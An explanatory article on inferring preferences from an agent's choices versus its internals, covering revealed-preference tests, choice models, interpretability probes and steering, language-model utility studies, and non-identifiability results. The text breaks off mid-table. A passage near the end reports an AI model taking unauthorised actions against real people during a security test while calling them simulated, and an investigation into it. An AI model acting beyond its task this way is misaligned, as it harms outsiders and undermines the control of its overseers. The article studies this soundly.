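# Black-box and white-box analysis of an agent's preferences: what each can and cannot establish

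## What does it mean to study a preference from outside or from inside?

A preference is a standing tendency to favour one option over another, such as a taste for chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Economists, neuroscientists and computer scientists attribute preferences to people, mice and language models, and study them in two broad ways. Black-box analysis uses only the offers an agent faces (its inputs) and the choices it makes (its outputs). White-box analysis examines the mechanism that turns those inputs into outputs, which is a nervous system in an animal and code or a trained network in a computer program.

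Suppose an agent meets two tubs of ice cream, one chocolate and one vanilla, a hundred times, and takes chocolate a hundred times. At least five mechanisms would leave exactly that record:

- The agent stores a value for each flavour, compares the two values and takes the tub with the higher one.
- It follows a fixed rule, "if there is chocolate, take it", and stores no value for anything.
- It always takes the left-hand tub, and the chocolate has always stood on the left.
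- It believes the vanilla has run out.
- It picks whatever it thinks the observer wants it to pick.

Only the agent that compares stored values uncontroversially prefers chocolate. Whether the agent with the fixed rule does too depends on whether a preference is a pattern of choices or a state behind them, which philosophers and economists dispute. The left-hand habit has nothing to do with flavour, and the agent with the false belief may well like vanilla better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts a choice between two pieces of candy, which might rest directly on a preference, with a choice of degree course, which depends on what the chooser believes the course will lead to. A choice of ice cream also depends on beliefs if the agent can be wrong about what is in the tub.

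The agent that wants to please does have a preference, but it is about the observer. In the same encyclopedia entry, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in the bowl, though she would take it if the bowl also held an orange. A host who saw only the refusal would conclude that Erna prefers no dessert to an apple.

### Preference, utility, policy, reward function

A preference compares options, so "the agent prefers chocolate to vanilla" states a preference but "the agent likes chocolate" does not. A utility is a number that a researcher assigns to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers, here u(chocolate) > u(vanilla). The numbers 2 and 1 work as well as 900 and 3, because in this simplest use only their order carries information. Economists once used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure, but the modern number is not meant to measure pleasure.

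A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. The hundred choices reveal only the part that covers one situation, or a hundred very similar ones. The rest specifies what the agent does when someone swaps the tubs, offers a choice between three scoops of vanilla and one of chocolate, or leaves the room.

A reward function represents what an agent wants by scoring states or actions. For the agent that compares values, it might give 1 to eating chocolate and 0 to eating vanilla. For the agent that wants to please, it gives 1 to a satisfied observer, whatever the flavour. Nobody can observe a person's reward function directly. Any algorithm that tries to recover it must assume some model of human preferences, whether or not its designers state that model, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a paper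 on training AI systems from human feedback.

### Experiments from the outside

In a black-box study, the researcher can change anything about the agent's input and observe what it does next. Three simple experiments of this kind reveal a lot about the ice-cream agent.

| Mechanism | Swap the tubs | Show it a full tub of vanilla | Let it choose when it believes nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
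| Compares stored values | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate |
| Follows a fixed rule | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate |
| Takes the left-hand tub | vanilla | chocolate | chocolate |
| Believes the vanilla has run out | chocolate | depends on its tastes | chocolate |
| Picks what the observer wants | chocolate | chocolate | depends on its tastes |

Experimenters vary the position or order of the options so that they don't mistake a habit of choosing the one on the left, for example, for a preference for the option itself. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, let mice choose between two liquids by licking one of two spouts, and varied which liquid was on which side from trial to trial. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, balanced both the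 side and the order of the juices they offered to monkeys. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked language models which of two tasks they would carry out, and randomised which task came first in the prompt.

The agent that compares values and the agent with the fixed rule give the same answer in every column. Varying the amounts helps a little. In one session, a mouse was roughly indifferent between one unit of the liquid it preferred and two units of the other, and the average exchange rate across all of Kuwabara and colleagues' sessions was 2.39. An agent with the rule "take chocolate" would turn down any quantity of vanilla, so such a trade-off rules out that rule, but not a longer one such as "take chocolate unless there is more than twice as much vanilla". More generally, even an agent's full policy is provably compatible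 with many different preferences.

### Three levels of knowledge

The 2020 essay *Learning human preferences*, by the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, borrows the terms "black-box" and "white-box" from system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of a system from measurements of it. The essay distinguishes three levels of knowledge. Black-box knowledge is knowledge of the policy. White-box knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning what modules it has, how each works and which feeds into which. Structured white-box knowledge, Armstrong's own term, adds labels identifying which modules are beliefs, which are preferences and which select the action.

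A reader of the essay described the distinction in programming terms, and Armstrong agreed with the description. With a black box, you can run the program but cannot see the code. With a white box, you can step through the code line by line, but the variables and functions have random strings for names. With structured white-box knowledge, they have sensible names.

A researcher can have an agent's whole wiring diagram and still be unable to say what the agent prefers, without knowing what its parts represent. Suppose a researcher opens up the ice-cream agent and finds two stored numbers, 7 linked to chocolate and 0 linked to vanilla, and a circuit that picks the tub with the higher number. The numbers could be how much the agent values each flavor. They could also be its estimates of how many scoops remain in each tub, in which case this is the agent that believes the vanilla has run out,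 and it could prefer either flavor.

Armstrong also distinguishes access, meaning what a researcher can do with the agent, from knowledge, meaning what the researcher learns about it. In principle, complete access at one level gives complete knowledge at that level, since someone who can run the agent in any environment can work out its entire policy. The interesting problems arise when a researcher wants knowledge at a higher level than their access, or has only partial access. For example, a researcher who only sees the agent choose between the same two tubs a hundred times has partial black-box access.

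For a program, researchers can come fairly close to the complete kind, because they can restart it from the same state as often as they like. This is harder with people and animals. *Transparent brains*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, describes its author's preference for pistachio ice cream over strawberry, which holds only some of the time and depends on being full or cold and perhaps on pistachio seeming more stylish. No experimenter can put a person back in the same state for a second trial.

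Much real work mixes black-box and white-box analysis, and is usually called "grey-box". Armstrong's example is how people understand one another. They watch behaviour and interpret it with a theory of mind, so a speaker who freezes on stage looks frightened to them. In system identification, the term refers more specifically to choosing a family of models in advance and then narrowing it down with black-box data.

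People who test AI models use the same words for levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "black-box" for the ability to query a model and see its outputs, "grey-box" for some limited view of its internals, and "white-box" for full access, including the ability to retrain it. Each level includes the ones below it, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out, so a white-box researcher can still run every black-box experiment. None of these levels supplies Armstrong's labels, because the numbers in a trained network don't come with descriptions of what they represent.

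### What there is to find inside

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other cells. Researchers can use a fine electrode to record its firing rate, the number of pulses per second. Kuwabara and colleagues recorded from the lateral orbital area, a region at the front of the mouse brain, and found cells that fired faster as the value of the offer on one side went up, regardless of which liquid was offered.

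Stimulation uses an electric current or light to make neurons fire, and silencing stops them from firing. The method that uses light is called optogenetics. *Making Sense of Optogenetics* (Guru, Post and colleagues, 2015) explains that researchers first engineer chosen neurons to produce a light-sensitive protein. Light of the right colour then activates or silences those neurons, depending on the protein. The effect is reversible, and *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders* puts its timing on the scale of milliseconds.

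Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the lateral orbital area by using light to activate its inhibitory cells, which suppress the neurons around them. The mice still made choices, but more erratically, and in five of the seven animals the bias towards one side grew stronger. With the area silenced, a mouse that had been comparing values behaved somewhat more like the agent that takes the left-hand tub.

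A language model is an artificial neural network, which computes in layers. It splits its input text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through the layers, each of which revises them. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation" for the list at a given layer and token position. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

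A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights that a researcher has fitted so that the sum predicts some quantity. Gilg and colleagues turned their models' choices between tasks into a utility for each task, and then fitted

û = w·x + b

where x is the list of activations for a task, w the list of weights, b a constant and û the predicted utility. They call w the preference vector. If the options were desserts, the same procedure would search for weights that give "chocolate ice cream" a higher score than "vanilla ice cream".

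In steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction, such as a multiple of w, to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the activation from the same place in the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation was enough to produce the difference.

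Researchers can also use patching to test whether a model's choice depends on a task's position in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues took the activations at the end of a prompt that offered two tasks and pasted them into a prompt that offered the same tasks in the opposite order. The model's choice flipped about 84% of the time. When the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the choice still flipped about 31% of the time. They tentatively conclude that the activations carry both the slot the model is going to pick and the task it favoured.

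### Reading a signal and intervening on it

Recording a firing rate or fitting a probe reads a signal, while stimulation, silencing, steering and patching change one. The difference matters a good deal when an agent picks chocolate every time, because everything that distinguishes the two tubs is then correlated with its choice. A cell that responded to brown would predict this agent's behaviour perfectly. Gilg and colleagues, who also use ice cream as an example, distinguish representing it as cold, which is descriptive, from representing it as good, which is evaluative. An accurate probe might in principle have found either.

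The same puzzle arises with human brains. Practical Ethics describes a University of Toronto experiment in which software used infrared light passing through the skull to predict which of two drinks a person preferred. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some participants had imagined the taste of the drinks, and others had imagined situations in which they enjoyed them. Because the researchers tuned the software to each person, it could predict the answer in both cases, so its success does not show what it was measuring.

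Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the ice-cream agent, the lowest rung covers whether a signal goes along with choosing chocolate, the middle rung covers whether changing the signal changes the choice, and the top rung covers whether the agent would have taken the vanilla on a particular occasion had the signal been weaker. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next rung up. A probe that predicts choices shows that the choice can be decoded from a layer, but not whether the network uses that information. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists probes as needing little compute but offering no causal guarantees, and patching as the gold standard for causal attribution.

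Gilg and colleagues found that a probe can predict a model's utilities well even when steering barely changes its choices. Their probe predicted utilities slightly better in Qwen-3.5-122B (a correlation of 0.946) than in Gemma-3-27B (0.874), but steering shifted Gemma's probability of choosing the favoured task by 0.94 and Qwen's by only 0.06. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and steering along a single direction tends to have weaker effects on models of Qwen's design, so Qwen's choices may still depend on a preference signal that this method did not change.

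According to Joshi and colleagues, even a successful intervention shows only that changing a part of the system changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, not that the part is *the* mechanism. In Kuwabara and colleagues' experiment, mice learned what was on offer by smell, and the virus that delivered the light-sensitive protein had spread a little into neighbouring regions, some of which process odours. A mouse that could no longer smell the offers would also choose erratically, so Kuwabara and colleagues compared how far the virus had reached into each region with how badly each of five animals chose. More virus went with worse choices only in the lateral orbital area, which is some evidence against the smell explanation, though five mice is a small sample.

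## What can choices alone establish?

Without looking inside an agent, a researcher can test whether any stable preference could have produced a given record of its choices. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the approach in 1938, wanted to define preferences as choices and leave mental states out of economics. Most economists did not adopt this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they kept these tests, which grew out of his idea.

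### A consistency test for purchases

Suppose Ana and Ben each spend $10 on ice cream on Monday and another $10 on Tuesday. On Monday a scoop of chocolate costs $1 and a scoop of vanilla costs $2. On Tuesday the prices are reversed. Ana and Ben buy the same thing on Tuesday but different things on Monday.

| Bundle | Who bought it | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chocolate, 1 vanilla | Ana, Monday | $10 | $17 |
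| 2 chocolate, 4 vanilla | Ben, Monday | $10 | $8 |
| 4 chocolate, 2 vanilla | Ana and Ben, Tuesday | $8 | $10 |

On Monday Ana could have bought her Tuesday bundle for $8, but she bought eight scoops of chocolate and one of vanilla instead, which reveals a preference for the Monday bundle. On Tuesday she couldn't afford the Monday bundle, which would have cost $17, so her two purchases are consistent.

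Ben, by contrast, buys more of whichever flavour costs more. On Monday he could have bought his Tuesday bundle and had $2 left for extra scoops, but he turned it down. On Tuesday he could have bought his Monday bundle and also had $2 left, but he turned that down too. If he always likes more ice cream better than less, no fixed preference could lead him to make both choices.

The general rule covers any number of goods and purchases. Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. If an agent buys x at prices p, then x is *directly revealed preferred* to every bundle y that it could have afforded instead, meaning p·x ≥ p·y. The preference is strict if y would have cost less, so that p·x > p·y. A bundle is *revealed preferred* to another if a chain of direct comparisons leads from the first to the second. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, usually shortened to GARP, is then:

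If x is revealed preferred to y, then y is not strictly directly revealed preferred to x.

In other words, if a chain of choices leads from x to y, the agent must never have bought y when x was cheaper.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if an agent's purchases pass this kind of test, some utility function fits them. Under the modern form of Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function under which a little more of something is always better and each purchase has the highest utility the agent could afford at the time. Without the condition that more is better, every list would fit some utility function, because an agent indifferent between all bundles could buy anything.

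The theorem also supplies a recipe for finding the function. Look for a number u and a positive number λ for each purchase, so that for every pair of purchases s and t

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λ_t is roughly the utility of an extra dollar on that occasion. For Ana the two inequalities are

u_Tue ≤ u_Mon − 2λ_Mon and u_Mon ≤ u_Tue + 7λ_Tue,

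and u_Mon = 2, u_Tue = 0 with both λs equal to 1 satisfies them. For Ben they are

u_Tue ≤ u_Mon − 2λ_Mon and u_Mon ≤ u_Tue − 2λ_Tue.

Adding Ben's two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_Mon + λ_Tue), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Ana's numbers yield a utility function for c scoops of chocolate and v of vanilla: the smaller of c + 2v − 8 and 2c + v − 10. It scores her Monday bundle 2 and her Tuesday bundle 0, and on each day nothing she could afford scores higher than what she bought. But u_Mon = 7 also satisfies the inequalities, and gives a different function, the smaller of c + 2v − 3 and 2c + v − 10. The first function scores five scoops of each flavour above her Monday bundle, 5 to 2, while the second scores them below it, 5 to 7. Ana never had enough money for five scoops of each, so her purchases don't show which she prefers. Further purchases at other prices and budgets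 would narrow the range of functions that fit.

A pass can also mean very little. Someone who split each day's $10 between the flavours at random would produce a contradiction like Ben's only one time in nine. A strong test needs many overlapping budgets rather than just two.

A failure also has several possible explanations. Ben's tastes may have changed overnight, or he may have been buying for a guest on Monday. He may also take a high price as a sign of good ice cream, in which case a $2 scoop and a $1 scoop are different options to him, though GARP treats bundles with the same contents as the same option.

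Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must be consistent in this way. The best-known argument for this requirement is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. A dealer can trade her from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, leaving her with her original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she will pay something for the next swap no matter how much she has already spent.

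Other cycles look fairly reasonable. Suppose three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. A chooser prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the two boxes equally attractive in the other colours. Because a different colour decides each comparison, her preferences form a cycle even though she never changes her mind about any of the balls.

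### From choice rates to utilities

Real agents' choices also vary from one trial to the next. An agent that takes chocolate 73 times out of 100 repeatedly contradicts itself by the standard of GARP, yet it clearly leans towards chocolate. To measure how strongly it leans, researchers assume that each option has an average utility plus random noise, and that the agent takes whichever option has the higher total on that trial.

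In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing chocolate depends on the difference between the two utilities:

P(chocolate) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_choc − u_van)).

Turning the formula round gives the difference from the choice rate:

u_choc − u_van = ln(P / (1 − P)).

An agent that chooses chocolate 73% of the time has a utility difference of ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. A rate of 50% gives a difference of 0, and a rate of 90% gives about 2.2.

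The Thurstone model uses bell curves. Each option's utility has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(chocolate) = Φ((μ_choc − μ_van) / √(σ_choc² + σ_van²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A rate of 73% now corresponds to a difference of 0.61 combined standard deviations. The two models use different units, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and usually make similar predictions.

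Both models scale the utility difference by the noise. An agent with a strong preference that is often distracted can choose chocolate as often as an agent with a mild preference that pays close attention. We therefore can't infer from a difference of 1 how much an agent cares about ice cream, and comparing differences between agents is risky.

With only two flavours, the model fits any choice rate perfectly, so the fit is not evidence for the model. A third flavour makes the model testable. Suppose the agent picks chocolate over vanilla 73% of the time and vanilla over strawberry 73% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, each rate implies a utility difference of about 1, so chocolate and strawberry differ by about 2 and the agent should pick chocolate over strawberry 88% of the time. The Thurstone model, with the same noise for every flavour, predicts 89%. If the agent instead picks strawberry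 half the time, no single scale of utilities describes it well.

With many options, a computer searches for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Gilg and colleagues obtained the utilities for their probe this way. If an agent takes chocolate a hundred times out of a hundred, the best-fitting difference in utility is infinite, because any finite difference would predict an occasional choice of vanilla. Such a record supports only a lower limit. With 95% confidence, the agent's true rate of choosing chocolate is above 97%, which makes the Bradley-Terry difference at least about 3.5.

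A more useful measure is an exchange rate like the one Kuwabara and colleagues found in mice, the ratio of amounts at which the agent chooses each side half the time. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* describes a similar experiment with milkshakes. People chose repeatedly between two images on a screen, each standing for a particular combination of the same two shakes, and a tube delivered the chosen combination into their mouths. If a person chooses two combinations equally often when offered both, those combinations lie on the same indifference curve. The slope of the curve is the rate at which that person trades one shake for the other. The design copies an earlier experiment on rhesus monkeys. Monkeys will sit through many more trials, so researchers can also test whether the curves predict choices between combinations that weren't used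 to draw them.

### How coherent are a language model's choices?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the Thurstone model to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth. They then asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and it had to answer "A" or "B". They always asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, and in most experiments they asked it ten times.

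There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues asked about a selection of these pairs, focusing on those that looked close or included rarely tested outcomes. They then fitted a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome and scored the result on comparisons left out of the fit.

The fitted utilities predicted these comparisons better for larger models than for smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An agent that answers at random produces cycles in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, while the largest models did so in less than 1%. This is strong evidence of a consistent ordering, though the models all date from before 2025 and today's are far more capable.

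A second test used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. An agent has the *expected utility property* if its utility for a lottery equals the average of its utilities for the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. We can predict which gambles such an agent will take from the sizes of the differences between its utilities, not just their order. The larger models came closer to having this property, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as those of election outcomes.

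To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied quantities and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

for N units of each good. For ice cream, if a is 1 for both flavours while b is 1 for chocolate and 0 for vanilla, one scoop of chocolate is worth about 2.7 scoops of vanilla. Applied to human lives, the method gave an uncomfortable answer. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

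Some models often gave the same letter in whichever order the options appeared, like the ice-cream agent that always takes the left-hand tub. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the question doesn't allow it. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. If GPT-4o had only a habit of answering "A", it would have kept answering "A" after both changes. Averaging over the two orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, also made the utilities fit better across a wide range of models.

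All of these answers concern imaginary outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues class their main method as *stated* preference because they asked the models what they preferred. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and compared each answer with the utilities. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many options, but the utilities still failed to predict many of the answers.

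### What happens when the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the unequal valuation of lives came partly from the forced choice. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. On the four-point scale, the model had to favor one country over the other, and its answers produced a ranking. The five-point scale added a middle option for "no preference", which GPT-4o chose in every comparison.

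Both results are compatible with a weak preference. A person who says "either is fine" may still take chocolate every time someone insists on an answer. The results are also compatible with no preference and a consistent way of breaking ties. Or the model may have learned that "no preference" is the proper reply to questions about the value of lives, in which case its neutral answer may be a poor guide to its other choices. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny such a preference if asked directly.

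Varying the number of lives on each side could help distinguish a tie-break from an exchange rate of ten to one, because only the tie-break should give way as soon as one side offers more lives. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not estimate exchange rates, so their experiment does not directly test the ten-to-one figure. It does show that the figure can't be presented as a general fact about how GPT-4o values lives without mentioning that it came from forced choices.

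In other experiments, they found similar sensitivity in five leading models of the time. They asked the models 180 survey questions and changed only the presentation, for example by listing the answers from "not at all important" to "very important" instead of the reverse. On a scale from 0 to 1, countries' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.114. Changing the presentation often moved a model's answers by more than that.

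They also had models judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. The ratings shifted when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and when the prompt cast them as a careers coach instead of a hiring manager.

Mazeika and colleagues had found the opposite. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, relabelled the options and put the questions inside pages of computer code. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly in the two models they tested. The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because every version that Mazeika and colleagues tried still forced a choice between two options. Also, a correlation across outcomes as different as an asteroid strike and a free kayak can stay high even if many close comparisons flip,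 and questions about cultural attitudes involve mostly close comparisons. A reasonable reading is that these models had a stable ordering of outcomes that differ a lot, but gave much less stable answers when the options were nearly equal or the question allowed them to abstain.

### Varying one fact at a time

Sensitivity to format makes it hard to summarise an agent's preference in a single number, but researchers can use deliberate changes to find out what a choice depends on. They change one fact, hold everything else fixed, and compare the choice rates. If an agent chooses chocolate over vanilla 73% of the time, but only 50% of the time after the researcher dyes the vanilla brown, then colour matters to its choice. If the rate stays at 73%, colour made no detectable difference under those conditions.

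Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, used this method to compare what language models state in general with what they choose in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete scenarios that changed one factor at a time. They measured the gap as the difference between the share of answers that favoured a principle in the general questions and the share that favoured it in the scenarios. For example, a model that favours chocolate in nine out of ten general questions and five out of ten scenarios has a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu, Wang and Han left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave a neutral reply to most of the general questions.

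In one case, GPT-4.1 agreed that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. When told it was Peter, it picked the better-looking candidate over the one who earned more. When told it was Kate, with the same looks and income as Peter, it picked the higher earner. Gu and colleagues asked why, and its explanation cited compatibility but didn't mention gender. The experiment is better evidence about what drove the choice than that explanation, since only the names and genders had changed. But it can't show whether the chooser's gender or the candidates' gender mattered, because the candidates also changed from women to men.

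The size of the average gap is harder to interpret because the general question in this case was about what people do, while the scenarios were about what a fictional character would do. A model's answer that most people prefer chocolate is consistent with its choosing vanilla when it plays Kate.

Gu and colleagues also computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives extra weight to choices that seemed very unlikely given the general answers. It was 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. They take this to mean that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply than Gemini's. But both measures are calculated from the same recorded answers, so the difference describes the pattern of those answers and doesn't establish what reasoning produced them.

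A researcher who changes one fact at a time can also miss facts that matter only in combination. An agent that switches to vanilla only when it is both full and cold will still take chocolate if the researcher makes it full on one day and cold on another. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 16 facts that can each be present or absent have 65,536 combinations.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced that problem when they investigated an incident from July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions against real people outside the test, while stating that they were simulated. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. A false belief would explain the behaviour, as it explains the agent that ignores the vanilla because it thinks the tub is empty. If that explanation is right, the model should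 stop once it learns that the people are real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation to find out. They took a summary of the model's work up to that point and added up to 16 randomly selected facts indicating that the people were real and outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation. With about four facts added, the model answered more often than not that going ahead would harm real people and was outside its task. But when left to continue the task, it went ahead in every run they observed, even with all 16 facts. Adding an explicit instruction not to proceed stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

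The behaviour depended heavily on the instruction and hardly at all on the facts about the people. This counts against the simple version of the false-belief explanation but doesn't quite refute it, because what the model answers when asked may differ from what it assumes while working, and it often kept describing the people as simulated during the task. The replay was also a simulation, as the models sometimes suspected. The facts were added all at once, so the experiment shows their combined effect but not the effect of each one.

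A thorough set of experiments like these might establish that the ice-cream agent ranks chocolate above vanilla and vanilla above strawberry, and that its choices almost never form a cycle. The experiments might also establish that it will trade one scoop of chocolate for three of vanilla but not for two, and that its choices change with the label on the tub but not with the side the tub is on. These findings hold for the kinds of question, the quantities and the facts that the researcher tried.

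## Why can choices alone not single out the preference behind them?

Suppose a researcher had unlimited time and learned the ice-cream agent's entire policy, so that none of its choices could ever come as a surprise. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the agent likes chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this by dividing an agent into two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit a policy π if

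p(R) = π.

At least three pairs fit an agent that always takes chocolate.

| Agent | Reward for chocolate | Reward for vanilla | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | takes the option with the highest reward |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Rule-follower | 0 | 0 | takes chocolate, whatever the rewards are |

We can build the same three pairs for any policy, however complicated. The maximiser's reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The minimiser's reward function reverses the sign of those rewards, and its planner picks the actions with the lowest reward. The rule-follower's planner contains the whole policy and ignores rewards, so it produces the same policy with any reward function, and every reward function therefore fits every policy.

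A choice on its own may provide no evidence about the preference behind it. Suppose an agent choosing between chocolate and vanilla prefers chocolate, prefers vanilla or is indifferent, and a planner is any table that assigns one flavour to each of those three cases. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such planners, so there are 24 possible pairs of a planner and a preference. Seeing the agent take chocolate eliminates 12 of them. Of the 12 that remain, four contain a preference for chocolate, four a preference for vanilla and four indifference. A researcher who started out thinking all 24 pairs equally likely would therefore still think the three preferences equally likely.

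This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Buying it chocolate is the best choice for the maximiser and the worst for the minimiser. Deciding by coin toss halves the average loss in the worst case, and no strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that generalises this: whatever a helper does, some reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

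### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing.

By this measure, no pair can be much simpler than the policy it fits, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. The maximiser, the minimiser and the rule-follower each consist of the policy plus an instruction or two, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Every sensible pair also has an opposite, in which all the rewards change sign and the planner changes them back before using them. Two minus signs add very little to a program, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact reverse.

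The sensible pair is therefore, at best, only as simple as several absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complex, though they offer this as a conjecture. A sensible account of a person has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. The policy specifies what each person would pay but not how much of that price is a mistake, so a sensible account has to add that information.

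People disagree about such verdicts. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If the verdict is extra information, it makes the description of the sensible pair longer. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a 20-bit verdict would make the sensible pair about a million times less probable than a pair without it.

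A program that stores a taste for chocolate once and uses it in a thousand situations is much shorter than a list of a thousand choices, so favouring simplicity should help find a compact program for the policy. But simplicity doesn't determine which part of that program to call the preference, because the rule-follower's planner can contain the same program, stored taste included, alongside a reward function that is zero everywhere. A researcher who can see the mechanism faces the same difficulty.

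The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character long, but only by already knowing that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to languages in which simple operations, such as negation and finding a maximum, have short programs. They also consider other measures of complexity. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs in the table, but a researcher can combine those pairs into one that meets the requirement, in which the agent follows a rule in some situations and maximises in the rest.

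### Ambiguity in a perfectly rational agent

Suppose the researcher knows that the agent is perfectly rational and always acts to get the most reward it can. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies how to recover a reward function from the behaviour of such an agent. The problem is called "inverse" because in ordinary reinforcement learning a program starts with a reward function and learns how to behave.

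Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions usually fits an agent's observed behaviour. If the agent picks chocolate in a single choice between two tubs, the reward for chocolate only has to be at least as high as the reward for vanilla. Rewards of 1 for chocolate and 0 for vanilla fit, but so do rewards of 0 for both, since everything an indifferent agent does is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb gives a definite answer, but the agent's own reward function needn't be the one with the widest margin.

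The ambiguity gets worse when actions have consequences. Let s be the agent's current state and s' the next one, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which the agent discounts rewards for each step it has to wait. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the optimal policy stays the same if we replace R with

R' = R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

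where Φ, the potential, assigns any number we like to each state. This change is called potential shaping.

For example, suppose the agent stands at a street corner. The left path leads to a chocolate stall and the right path to a vanilla stall. At either stall, the agent can only eat what is sold there, and then the episode ends. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 at the chocolate stall, −10 at the vanilla stall, and 0 at the corner and at the end.

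| Step | R | Added by shaping | R' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk left to the chocolate stall | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
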